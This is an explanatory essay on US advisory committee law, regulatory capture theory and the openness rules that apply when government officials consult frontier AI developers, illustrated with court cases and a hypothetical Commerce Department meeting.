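# Government Consultation with Frontier AI Developers: Advisory Committee Law, Closed Briefings and Protection against Capture

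## Advisory committees, capture and why governments consult AI developers

Governments that make policy on advanced AI regularly ask the companies that build it for facts and advice. The most important of these are the frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They know things about their models that officials cannot find out without their help, but supplying the facts behind a rule also gives them a chance to shape the rule.

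The main US law on outside advice to the executive branch is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (the Act), now chapter 10 of title 5 of the US Code. It requires advisory groups with non-government members to have charters, open meetings, public records and balanced membership. The Act addresses a problem that also arises when governments consult AI developers. Officials need to hear from people with a stake in a decision, but those people have their own interests in what they tell them.

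### What developers know

When a developer is halfway through training a new model, its staff know how much computing power they have committed, when they expect to finish and what they plan to train next. Once early versions run, the staff know what the model can do, perhaps months before release, and how well its safeguards hold. If the model misbehaves in an internal test, or an intruder gets into the company's systems, the staff hear of it first, and possibly nobody else ever does. Government officials see the released product and whatever the company has chosen to publish.

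This gap matters more at the frontier because new capabilities tend to appear there first. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year. A government that can examine frontier models can therefore see what many more people, some of them malicious, will soon have. Ball lists tasks for which only a developer could take primary responsibility, including giving officials a model to test for national security risks before release. Ball would also apply oversight to the whole company, so that it covers models used only internally. Officials depend most on the company for access to these models, because they can't ask to test a model they don't know exists.

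Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that lawmakers cannot gather the local, fast-changing knowledge that detailed technology rules require. Agencies that lack expertise and resources turn to experts in the regulated industry, and the largest technology firms are then likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson concludes that legislatures should mostly leave AI to general law, such as contract, fraud and negligence. That would leave companies fewer rules to shape, but governments would still need to consult them, because even a government with no AI statute has to defend its own networks and judge whether a new model makes attacks on them easier.

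### What counts as capture

Capture usually means that regulation comes to serve the industry it regulates. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He reasoned that established firms usually prefer the state to keep rivals out rather than give a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. State weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s were tighter where rail hauls were short, because trucks threatened the railways most on those routes. Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards.

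Stigler's article became the standard source for the idea of regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that it never used the phrase. One weakness of its method is that Stigler inferred a regulation's purpose from its effects, presuming that whoever gained from it had arranged it. Nearly every regulation moves money from one party to another, so a search for winners will always find some. A later critique in the online magazine ProMarket puts Stigler's famous sentence first among the article's faults, because it claims too much.

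Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. On their definition, capture is the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should be able to supply:

1. an account of the public interest, stated clearly enough that someone could show it to be wrong;
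2. evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. evidence that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

The public interest is the hardest of these to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, has suggested inferring it from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works less well for a new technology on which Congress has not yet legislated, because an agency then has no statutory purpose to depart from. Proof of intent is also scarce. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the closest thing to a proven American case, but even there they think the evidence that the airlines caused the result remains elusive. They accept that their test will miss some real capture, and think false alarms are currently the bigger problem.

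Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. It is weak when the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. Stigler described capture that produces rules to shut out competitors, but an industry can also get its rules loosened or left unenforced, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. A frontier developer could gain from either form, through a licence that small rivals cannot afford or a safety rule that nobody enforces.

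A dispute over credit card fees shows why a company that persuades officials has not necessarily captured them. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank, arguing that the late fees on her card broke California law. During the case, the bank's main federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which meant that only South Dakota law applied to them. Citibank had based its card business in South Dakota because the rules there suited it. Twenty-five states backed Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won.

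When a regulator exempts banks from fifty different sets of state fee limits, it looks like capture. James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, sharply criticizes the bank regulators of that period but still finds capture hard to prove. The exemption arguably made credit cheaper, in which case the public did not clearly lose. The regulator may also have exempted the banks simply because it read the statute that way, in which case the banks did not cause the result. Similarly, if a frontier developer talks an agency out of a reporting requirement, the company has influenced the agency, but it may also have been right about the requirement.

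Some forms of industry power do not fit the strict test well. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how a party can gain control of a regulatory decision by supplying too much information. US law requires an agency writing a rule to consider everything outsiders submit, and sets almost no limit on how much they submit. A well-funded company can send technical comments, memoranda and petitions for the whole life of the rule. Public interest groups run out of the time, money or expertise needed to read them, and drop out. The agency is left with a lopsided record and threats of lawsuits mostly from one side. Wagner argues that information capture works even on officials who are determined to resist it, and that it can happen even when the company is not trying to manipulate anything.

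Wagner's main cases are pollution and toxics rules, where the problem is too much information, but with frontier AI the problem may well be too little. Wagner counts secrecy among the burdens that one party can impose on the others, and the idea extends easily to a developer that decides which test results officials see and how it presents them. In this wider sense, information capture covers control over the volume, framing or supply of the facts on which officials depend.

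Cultural capture, Kwak's term, instead shapes officials' outlook. Regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, regard as higher in status, or know socially. Some of the evidence comes from laboratory games. In one, players offered more money to people whom the experimenters had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. An official who trained alongside a developer's researchers, admires their skill and meets them at conferences is open to all three influences, and may sincerely believe that the company's position is in the public interest.

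Kwak concedes that it is usually impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, since people always have several reasons for what they believe. Cultural capture does not always meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, because the industry may not have planned it. But a government that guards only against bribes and lucrative job offers has no protection from it.

### The 1972 Act

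American officials took outside advice long before a law governed the practice, as a former committee member recalls in the Project On Government Oversight's *Federal Advisory Committees*. By the early 1970s, Congress had come to distrust how they did so. Committees met in private, could represent only one side of a question, and could continue after they were no longer needed. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which President Nixon signed in October 1972, was one of several openness laws of the period. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Advisory Committee Meetings Often Closed, and More from CRS* (2015), it was meant to counter abuse of the committee process and secure "a modicum of fairness" for competing views.

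An advisory committee is, roughly, a group that the President or an agency sets up or uses to obtain advice, though courts have written a good deal about which groups count. Congress can create one by statute, the President by directive and an agency head on the agency's own authority. The General Services Administration (GSA)'s *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) management overview* calls a committee discretionary if the agency head may set it up or end it at will, and non-discretionary if a statute or the President requires it. GSA manages federal buildings and purchasing, and its Committee Management Secretariat consults with agencies when they create, renew or end committees, writes the regulations under the Act and runs a public database of committees.

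Before a new committee meets, the agency files a charter that sets out the committee's purpose, duties and expected cost. The agency also appoints the members, and the Act requires the membership to be fairly balanced in its points of view and in the functions the committee performs. A government employee called the designated federal officer approves each agenda, attends each meeting and can adjourn it. The agency announces meetings in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, normally at least 15 days ahead. The public may attend or send in views, with narrow exceptions, and the committee keeps minutes and makes its papers available.

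The committee then delivers its recommendations, usually in a report. The agency may ignore them unless a statute provides otherwise. A committee normally expires after two years if nobody renews it. Every year, according to GSA's *Annual Comprehensive Review (ACR) Reports*, the Secretariat also considers whether each committee is doing its job and whether to revise its duties, merge it with another or close it.

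The Act has already been applied to AI policy. *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), describes the group's lawsuit against the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress had asked the commission for recommendations on AI and defence, and it did much of its work in secret. After the courts ruled that the Act applied, the commission had to hold public meetings and give EPIC thousands of pages of records under the Act and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request existing agency records.

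### Openness, balance and resistance to capture

Any consultation between a government and the companies it may regulate can be judged on its openness, balance and resistance to capture. It is open if outsiders can find out that it is happening and follow it early enough to make a difference. It is balanced if the people consulted hold the range of views relevant to the decision. Its resistance to capture depends largely on whether officials can check what the companies tell them and decide against the companies.

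A consultation can be open, balanced or independently verified without being all three. A televised hearing with five developers and no critic is open but unbalanced, while a confidential panel that includes the developers' fiercest opponents is balanced but closed. If officials met a single company in private, then obtained its model and tested it themselves, the process would be neither open nor balanced, but they would not have to take the company's word for the result.

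The Act directly addresses openness and balance, which Congress could hope would also protect against capture. Wagner gives a reason to doubt this. She lists the Act among the 1970s reforms that opened government to the public, and argues that the reformers did not foresee how large volumes of technical material could hide decisions again. She blames the failure to make participants sort and shorten what they submit, rather than openness itself.

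### The committees today

For decades the number of committees was stable at around 1,000. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act* lists 1,009 committees for fiscal year 2015, with about 72,200 members, 7,421 meetings and a total cost of $367 million, or about $364,000 per committee. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, counted nearly 960 committees in fiscal year 2019. The cost figures are rough. In a 2020 review, GAO checked 11 committees and found that about 29 per cent of the cost entries in GSA's database disagreed with the agencies' own records.

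On 19 February 2025 President Trump issued an executive order, "Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy". The Fulcrum reported that a senior GSA official cited the order to explain the termination of one advisory committee. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* (2025) used preliminary GSA data to count about 160 terminations in the fiscal year that ended that September, or about 15 per cent of all committees. Since 1997 an average of 39 committees had closed and 47 had been created each year; the Trump administration had created six. Agencies had advised against almost a third of the closures. The number might have been higher, but Congress had created more than 580 of the committees, and agencies cannot close many of those alone.

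GSA's overview, last updated in April 2026, still lists about 1,000 committees. That looks too high, because if 160 committees made up 15 per cent of the total, roughly 900 remained.

Even that number overstates how much advice the government gets through committees, because some exist only on paper. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed every member of about a dozen boards without abolishing the boards. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Checking In on USDOT Advisory Committees* reports that 30 "active" committees at the Department of Transportation held a total of 19 meetings in 2025, compared with 186 in the first year of Trump's first term. The consumer group Public Citizen found that Food and Drug Administration advisory committees met on 15 days in 2025, down from 41 the year before.

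White House officials in Trump's first term complained that too many unaccountable committees were slowing regulation. David Michaels, a former head of the federal workplace safety agency, told Bloomberg Law that the committees' advice is "virtually free" by government standards. Some members get a stipend, typically $200 a day, and others get only their travel costs.

Agencies still need advice after a committee is dissolved. The National Institutes of Health dissolved more than two dozen boards, whose work included reviewing grant applications, and moved much of that work to ad hoc panels. The Act does not cover those panels, so its guarantees of openness and balance no longer apply to the work they took over.

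## When a meeting with companies becomes an advisory committee

The Act's definition of an advisory committee determines whether officials need a charter, a public notice and an open meeting to consult AI companies. It covers "any committee, board, commission, council, conference, panel, task force, or other similar group" that a statute sets up, or that the President or an agency official has "established or utilized" to obtain the group's advice or recommendations. GSA's rules under the Act, reissued in December 2025 and published in the eCFR as *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), repeat the definition and list examples of activities that fall outside it.

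The definition and the rules together raise five questions:

1. Do the participants form a group, or are they a collection of individuals?
2. Did the government establish the group, or does it "utilize" it?
3. Does the group have any members who are not federal employees?
4. Do officials want the group's advice, or only facts?
5. Does an exception apply?

The Act applies to a group only if the government established or utilizes it, it has outside members, it gives advice, and no exception covers it. Most of the leading cases were decided on only one of these conditions.

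### A group or a collection of individuals

Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) note in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* that agencies give their advisory bodies many names, such as task forces, panels and working groups, but that the practical purpose is usually the same. Courts look at how the people involved work together rather than at what a body is called. The leading case dates from 1993, when President Clinton created a task force to propose healthcare legislation. Hillary Rodham Clinton chaired it, and cabinet members served on it. A separate working group of several hundred people gathered information for the task force. A doctors' association sued, and Judge Silberman (1993), in *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons, Inc. v. Clinton*, had to decide whether either body was an advisory committee.

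For the working group, the court looked for an organized structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose. Midpage, a legal research service, still gives those three features as the test on its page for a later case, *VoteVets Action Fund v. DVA* (2021). Silberman described a continuum from a small formal group that meets to produce collective advice to a loose set of people whom officials consult but who barely deal with one another. The judges could not tell from the record where the working group fell, so they sent the question back to the trial court.

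The number and importance of the attendees have little bearing on whether a group counts as an advisory committee. Three engineers who meet every week to rewrite a draft may well be one, while fifty chief executives who each speak for three minutes at a listening session are giving officials their individual opinions.

### Established or utilized by the government

For decades the Justice Department asked a committee of the American Bar Association (ABA), the professional body for lawyers, to assess possible federal judges. The committee investigated candidates and voted on them in confidence. The Washington Legal Foundation asked for the committee's reports and minutes and the names of the people it was considering. The committee refused, and the foundation sued. The dispute reached the Supreme Court in 1989 as *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice*.

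The ABA, not the department, had established the committee, but the department used its advice. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, called "utilize" a "woolly verb" that, read literally, would cover almost any organization whose opinion an official sought. He concluded from the Act's history that Congress had wanted to stop wasteful committees and biased proposals, and held that the Act did not reach the ABA committee. He called it a close question, and decided it this way partly to avoid ruling on whether Congress could regulate how a President takes advice on judges. Justice Kennedy thought the department obviously did utilize the committee, but would have held the Act unconstitutional in that setting.

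In 1994 the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many of the cases against federal agencies, turned Brennan's conclusion into a test of control by holding that the government "utilizes" a group only if it manages or controls that group. GSA's rules now define the word the same way. A trade association that runs its own affairs is therefore outside the Act, even if officials follow all of its advice exactly.

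A group that officials set up themselves needs no such control, and they can set one up without paperwork. On 28 December 2016, according to LexPlug's *VoteVets Action Fund v. DVA*, President-elect Trump attended a meeting at his Mar-a-Lago resort about reforming the Department of Veterans Affairs. Ike Perlmutter, Bruce Moskowitz and Marc Sherman had organized it. VoteVets, a veterans' advocacy group, alleged that the three went on to advise the department for nearly two years. Courthouse News reported more than 20 alleged meetings, some of them with senior officials at Mar-a-Lago. The department had filed no charter and published no notices.

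The trial court dismissed the case, but the D.C. Circuit revived it in an opinion by Judge Pillard (2021), holding that VoteVets had plausibly alleged that the government established or utilized what VoteVets called the "Mar-a-Lago Council". Officials can establish a committee by forming a group and choosing its members, even if they do both informally. In *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), by contrast, private actors had selected the committee's members, and the same court found that the government had not established it.

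The 2021 ruling decided only that the case could proceed, and no court found that the council broke the law. VoteVets' *U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs Acknowledges Trump's Mar-a-Lago Council Had Unusually Pervasive* reports that the parties settled after the department sent a letter acknowledging that the three men had "unusually pervasive access" to some of its senior political officials. The judges also left open how the Act applies when a group controls the agency, since the government "utilizes" a group only if it controls that group. Applied literally, this test could exempt an outside group that had completely captured an agency, provided the agency had not also established the group.

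### Members from outside the government

The Act exempts a group made up entirely of "full-time, or permanent part-time" federal officers or employees. A company executive on a short temporary appointment does not fit that description, so officials can't avoid the Act by hiring outside advisers for a few weeks. In the Clinton case, the court treated Hillary Clinton as the equivalent of a federal official, so the task force itself was exempt.

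Membership is harder to determine when outsiders take part in a committee without officially belonging to it. After the Clinton case, courts used a "de facto membership" doctrine. Fletcher (2004) describes it as applying the Act to an officially all-federal committee if private citizens take a sufficient part in its work. The main test of the doctrine involved the energy task force that President George W. Bush created nine days after taking office in 2001. Vice President Cheney led the task force, which delivered a national energy policy within five months. All its official members were federal officers. The Sierra Club, an environmental organization, and Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, sued for its records. According to The New York Sun's *Court Throws Out Lawsuit Against Cheney*, they alleged that energy executives and lobbyists had in effect become members, while officials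 shut out environmental groups.

The trial judge approved a wide demand for documents. In 2004 the Supreme Court called the demand overly broad and sent the case back to the D.C. Circuit, noting that the appeals court might have to reconsider whether the Act recognized de facto members at all. In May 2005 all eight appeals judges ruled for the government. Judge Randolph (2005) held in *In re Cheney* that a committee in the Executive Office of the President consists wholly of federal officials if the President has given nobody else a vote or, where the committee works by consensus, a veto. He compared outsiders to the aides who accompany members of Congress to hearings, whom nobody calls committee members even if they have great influence.

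The plaintiffs had not clearly alleged that any outsider had a vote, and sworn evidence from Cheney's office indicated that only federal employees attended the task force's meetings. Task force staff had met many outsiders separately. The task force's director said those sessions were held to collect individual views, and on that basis the court held that they were not committees either.

The ruling effectively ended the attempt to use the Act to find out who had taken part, as the National Security Archive (2005), a research group that campaigns for open government, noted the same day. Part of the answer emerged in 2007, when The Washington Post obtained a confidential White House list of the task force's meetings with interest groups. Cheney and his aides had held at least 40 of these meetings, mostly with energy producers, before officials met a delegation from environmental groups in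 April 2001. By then a first draft of the policy was largely complete.

FindLaw's *The Decision Dismissing the Lawsuit Against Vice President Dick Cheney* illustrates the test with Kenneth Lay, the head of the energy company Enron. Even if he had attended the task force's meetings, he would not have been a member without a vote or a veto. The example is hypothetical, but it describes the rule correctly. Under this rule, a company can supply most of the ideas in a policy without becoming a member of the committee that writes it.

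Randolph tied the test to the President's constitutional need for confidential advice and limited the holding to committees in the President's own office. A department such as Commerce could still invoke the test, but a court would have less reason to read the Act so strictly in that case.

### Advice or facts: the Climate Working Group

GSA's rules exclude groups that officials assemble "to exchange facts or information". This matters for AI because officials can usually say they met developers to learn about the technology. The Energy Department relied on the exclusion in 2025 and lost.

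In March 2025 the department formed a Climate Working Group of five scientists chosen by Energy Secretary Chris Wright: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. All five question mainstream climate science or policy. Their report, published that July, argued among other things that warming might do less economic damage than commonly believed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited it 22 times in a proposal to repeal its 2009 endangerment finding. That finding, the formal conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten health and welfare, supports much of US climate regulation.

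Two non-profit organizations, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued on 12 August. They said in their complaint (Environmental Defense Fund, 2025) that the group did not have "a single member" who agreed with the scientific consensus on the effects of climate change. Three weeks later the government told the court that the group no longer existed. It also argued that the Act had never applied, because the scientists had only exchanged facts with officials. Department reviewers had commented on a draft, and the scientists had made some changes in response.

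Judge William Young rejected that defence on 17 September. Young (2025), in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, compared the group with those in three earlier cases:

- In *Nader v. Baroody* (1975), the White House had brought in an entirely new set of people every two weeks to exchange views with officials. The Act did not apply.
- In *Food & Water Watch v. Trump* (2018), the participants likewise kept changing and never produced a report. The Act did not apply.
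- In *Heartwood v. U.S. Forest Service* (2006), an agency had assembled a team to write an ecological assessment and had expressly told it not to make recommendations. The Act applied anyway, because the agency wanted the assessment in order to make policy.

The climate scientists looked much more like the team in *Heartwood*. They were a defined group with a single task, and one round of comments on a draft did not turn their report into an exchange of information. Young also wrote that any reasonable jury would see advice in the report's conclusion, which called for "a more nuanced and evidence-based approach" to climate policy and for weighing the risks and benefits of a changing climate against the costs of action. He said that it "borders on sophistry" to call the report a mere literature review.

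The scientists had accepted the work on condition that no official would edit it. The Act still applied because Wright had invited the members himself, and working without official interference does not exempt a group that the government set up.

In the same order, Young refused a preliminary injunction. The plaintiffs wanted the group's records before EPA's comment period closed on 22 September, but he reasoned that they could still challenge a final repeal in court.

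In December the Justice Department stopped contesting the claim that the Energy Department had broken the Act, and Judge Young ordered the release of the group's records (Clark, 2025, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*). The two sides then disagreed over what the government could withhold, and on 23 January 2026 Young ordered it to disclose all 19 disputed emails in full, including the names of the draft's reviewers (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*).

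The emails made the "exchange of facts" defence look even weaker. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes one in which a political official told the scientists that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to EPA's endangerment finding. In another, an official said EPA would wait for their work and include it in the rule. The released records also indicate that the group met secretly at least 18 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026).

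Young entered judgment on 30 January 2026. He declared that the working group had been an advisory committee and that the violations were "established as a matter of law". He found that releasing the records had repaired the harm to the plaintiffs, and he dismissed EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had violated the Act. The department said it was pleased that he had refused to stop it from using the report or keeping it online. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* reports that when EPA made the repeal final, it stated in a footnote that it would not rely on the group or its report. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* lists no appeal, and its latest entry is the January judgment.

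The case is a narrow precedent. The government contested only the fact-exchange exclusion, so the court never had to decide, with arguments from both sides, how unbalanced a committee must be to break the law. Young is also a trial judge, so other courts do not have to follow his reasoning.

### The exceptions in GSA's rules

Some exceptions come from Congress, which has exempted the committees of the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve, among others. The rest of the eCFR list mostly applies the tests above to familiar situations. Agencies need no charter for:

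- groups in which each person gives individual advice;
- roundtables, workshops, listening sessions and meetings with a single person;
- meetings with existing organizations, such as trade associations, that want to present views they have already formed;
- meetings at which an agency explains its own views, or helps companies write guidance for themselves;
- bodies that mainly carry out government decisions rather than advise on them.

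A subcommittee is also mostly free of the Act's requirements if it reports only to its parent committee, and not directly to an agency.

The wording of one exemption is ambiguous. It covers small groups of experts that "do not involve regular meetings and collective recommendations", so an agency could claim that it protects a group that meets every month but never makes a joint recommendation. An older, more cautious list of exempt activities, *Activities Not covered by FACA* (2011), allowed meetings that an outside group requested in order to express its views, but warned against using them repeatedly or as a preferred source of advice.

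### One meeting with AI developers, and what changes the answer

The White House held a closed meeting with AI developers in August 2026, but the facts of an invented example are easier to change one at a time. Suppose the Commerce Department drafts a framework for testing frontier models, sends it to five developers, and invites them all to one two-hour meeting. Each company says what it would change. Nobody votes, and the companies submit nothing jointly.

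The department probably established whatever group exists, because it chose the participants. Under *VoteVets*, the lack of a formal order would not help the department. All five participants come from outside the government. They are also giving advice, because they are telling officials what a draft should say, not just supplying facts. The fact-exchange exclusion would cover a company's explanation of how long a test takes to run, but not its request to drop the test.

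The department's best argument is that the companies are not a group, because they met once, had no structure and each spoke for itself. These facts also fit the exclusion for individual advice. The Act therefore most likely does not apply, even though the department showed five companies an unpublished policy and asked them how to change it.

If officials telephone the five companies one at a time, there is almost no case for treating the companies as an advisory committee, even if they all raise the same objections. Some risk remains if officials pass each company's wording to the next until all five accept a single text, because a court might then treat the conversations as collective advice. None of the cases above decides the point.

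Now suppose that the same five companies meet every month to review each new draft. They would probably count as an advisory committee because, unlike the changing guests in *Nader v. Baroody*, they have a fixed membership, a purpose and a routine. The department could still argue that each company speaks only for itself, but that argument gets weaker with every meeting at which the companies respond to one another and settle on shared positions.

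**A joint recommendation.** The five companies would also probably become an advisory committee after a single meeting if officials asked them to agree on a list of changes, because the department would have picked a group, given it a task and asked for its collective view. Calling the result "technical feedback" would not help much, because the agency in *Heartwood* lost even though it had told its team not to recommend anything.

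Advisory committee law again does not apply if the developers' existing trade association draws up the same list on its own initiative and brings it to the department. The association is then in roughly the position of the ABA committee in 1989. Officials would receive the same advice from the same companies, but they would not have created or controlled the group that gave it.

The department could also form a task force of federal employees to write the framework and let the developers attend its meetings without a vote or a veto. *In re Cheney* would protect that arrangement if the task force were in the White House, but the protection is less certain at the Commerce Department.

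### Would a wide reading stop ordinary consultation?

The usual argument for reading the Act narrowly is that officials talk to outsiders all day, and if every meeting with two or more of them needed a charter, agencies would stop asking for advice or would take it secretly. Getting a charter is burdensome. Before a new discretionary committee can meet, the agency must consult GSA, explain in writing why the committee is essential, publish a notice at least seven days before filing the charter, and then file it. With the normal 15 days' notice of a meeting, the waiting periods alone can take about three weeks, which is too long if officials have just learned that a new model can break into hospital networks.

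This is a good argument against the literal reading of "utilized", but Brennan rejected that reading and courts have not adopted it. Even in *VoteVets*, a ruling for the plaintiffs, the D.C. Circuit said that asking independently formed organizations for their views "does not, without more, implicate the Act". The Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, quoted that passage in 2022. GSA's older guidance, the *Key Points and Principles* in the Code of Federal Regulations, gave the example of local residents who want to discuss the condition of a forest's trails. Officials could meet them without a charter as long as the agency had not set up the group and did not control it.

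Young's ruling doesn't restrict that kind of contact either. The Energy Department could have asked each of the five scientists for a separate opinion, or chartered the group and opened its meetings. It could not choose the members, give them a joint task, keep their work secret and then describe the result as an exchange of information. Applying the Act to such groups would slow some consultations, but would not stop officials from phoning a company.

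The present tests may well leave too many meetings outside the Act. Randolph wrote that a President "can easily create an advisory body" whose communications stay confidential, by appointing only federal employees and giving outsiders no vote. A developer that wants an agency to drop a testing requirement could succeed by seeing the draft early and persuading the people writing it, even without a vote on the drafting committee. It can do both in private meetings that the Act does not cover.

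## How meetings and records are opened or closed

Suppose the Commerce Department accepts that its monthly meetings with five AI developers amount to an advisory committee, and files a charter. The Act's openness requirements then apply to the committee. The U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* states them in general terms, such as "timely notice" of each meeting, and GSA's rules give the details.

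### From the notice to the minutes

The department must publish a notice at least seven days before each meeting. An agency head can allow shorter notice in exceptional circumstances, but the notice must give the reasons. Until December 2025 the minimum was 15 days, as Stuessy and Marchsteiner describe. GSA shortened it while rewriting many of its regulations, and the summary in GSA's *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2025) explains the changes to the committee rules only as streamlining and greater accountability. An agency must also wait seven days before filing a new discretionary committee's charter, so the two waiting periods now total about two weeks.

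The notice has to include an agenda and explain how to get the meeting papers and send comments. Anyone may file a written statement, whether or not it relates to a particular meeting. Under the eCFR rules, members of the public may speak to the committee only if the agency's guidelines permit it. A small AI company can therefore always object to a testing standard in writing, but it may have only a week to read a technical draft and find its flaws.

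After each meeting, the committee must have detailed minutes that list who was there, describe each matter discussed and attach the papers it received or approved. The chair has 90 days to certify them, so a committee that meets monthly could hold two more meetings before the chair certifies the minutes of the first. Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that GAO's 2020 review found lapses in minute-keeping at some committees.

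### Working papers without a request

People attending an open meeting can learn little if the members are discussing a draft the audience has not seen. This happened to Stephen Clapp, a reporter for the newsletter Food Chemical News. He attended many meetings of a committee that the Department of Health and Human Services had set up in 1989 to advise it on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) operated. On 28 February 1991, the committee's drafting subcommittee considered two drafts of the final report, and Clapp asked for copies. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Food Chemical News v. Advisory Committee* (1991), the committee's executive director refused and handed out a notice directing all document requests to the department's FOIA office.

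The newsletter sued, and the D.C. Circuit held in *Food Chemical News v. Department of Health and Human Services* (Edwards, 1992) that an agency must make a committee's papers available even without a FOIA request and, whenever practicable, on or before the day of the meeting. Otherwise, Edwards wrote, open meetings would be "meaningless". The committee had already published its report and ceased to exist, so the ruling came too late for Clapp's story, but it has governed later committees. GSA's *Public Access to Records (FACA)* quotes the holding to agencies, and the FDA interprets the Act the same way when it releases briefing papers for its own committees.

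An agency can still withhold papers that it reasonably believes fall under a FOIA exemption, and may then insist on a formal FOIA request. The D.C. Circuit held in *NRDC v. Johnson* (2007), reproduced on FindLaw, that a person does not have to file such a request before suing over a breach of the Act.

Agencies would most like to use the fifth exemption, which protects internal drafts and advice, but it covers few of an advisory committee's records. The Office of Legal Counsel (1988), which interprets the law for the executive branch, concluded that the exemption covers only privileged documents that an agency has prepared and sent to the committee. The committee's own drafts and working papers are open. If the five developers marked up a draft testing framework, the public could read their changes, even if the department could withhold its own privileged memo about the draft.

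### Who can close a meeting, and why

Only the agency head or a delegate can close a meeting. The designated federal officer must request the closure and cite one of the ten exemptions in the Government in the Sunshine Act, a 1976 law on open meetings. A committee of AI developers would probably rely on the exemptions for classified information and for trade secrets or confidential commercial information. Another exemption covers information whose early release would significantly frustrate a planned agency action.

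None of the Sunshine Act's ten exemptions lets a committee close a meeting just so that members can speak freely. In *Aviation Consumer Action Project v. C Washburn* (OpenJurist), officials wanted to close a Commerce Department board's meetings for that reason under FOIA's fifth exemption. The trial judge ruled that the exemption did not apply, and the officials appealed. Later in 1976, Congress made the Sunshine Act's exemptions the test for closing committee meetings and left out any equivalent of FOIA's fifth.

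The procedure used to include a legal check. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) advised that the agency's general counsel should review every request to close a meeting, but the current rules omit that step. Closing a meeting does not make it secret, because the agency must still:

- publish the notice, with the exemption it relies on;
- give anyone who asks a copy of the decision to close;
- keep detailed minutes, although it may be able to withhold parts of them;
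- see that the committee reports at least once a year on what it did in closed sessions.

Most committee meetings are closed, but this is weak evidence of how often committees give policy advice in private. Congressional Research Service figures for fiscal year 2015, now more than a decade old, show that 71.1 per cent of meetings were closed, 23.8 per cent were open and the rest were partly closed. Grant review committees and "special emphasis panels" held nearly 70 per cent of all meetings and closed 99.7 per cent of theirs. In a typical notice, the National Institutes of Health explains that it is closing a meeting because the grant applications could reveal patentable ideas and personal information.

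Excluding those two types of committee, the Congressional Research Service puts the closed share at 26.7 per cent of 2,589 meetings, but its own table leaves only 2,346 meetings. Its other totals imply that about three-quarters of the remaining meetings were fully open, about 16 per cent partly closed and about 8 per cent entirely closed, so the 26.7 per cent probably includes the partly closed ones.

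### Where the discussion can go instead

An agency that wants privacy may not need to close a meeting, because it can use a subcommittee, which is the widest gap in the openness requirements. The Act's definition of an advisory committee includes "any subcommittee or other subgroup thereof", but GSA exempts a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee. When GSA issued an earlier version of the eCFR rules in 2001, it reasoned that the Act's requirements apply in full to advisory committees and not at all to other groups. It counted subcommittees among the other groups because they advise the parent committee rather than the government.

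GSA limits the exemption by requiring a subcommittee to follow the open-meeting rules if the parent committee will adopt its advice without further deliberation. The rules do not specify how much deliberation is enough, so five developers could spend four months in a closed subcommittee writing a testing standard that the full committee then discusses in public for an hour.

EPIC, which sued the Federal Aviation Administration's Drone Advisory Committee in 2018, says the committee identified privacy as a top public concern, then ignored the issue and did much of its work in closed subcommittees. The lawsuit produced hundreds of pages of records, but the D.C. Circuit held in 2021 that the Federal Advisory Committee Act's disclosure duty did not cover the subgroups' own records.

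Members can also meet privately for "preparatory work", such as gathering information or analysing facts before a public meeting. The older rule allowed them to draft position papers in these sessions. The 2025 version drops that phrase and states that preparatory meetings "do not include deliberation", so the wording is stricter on this point. The distinction is hard to enforce when no outsiders are present, and two members who compare test results will easily move on to discussing what the committee should recommend.

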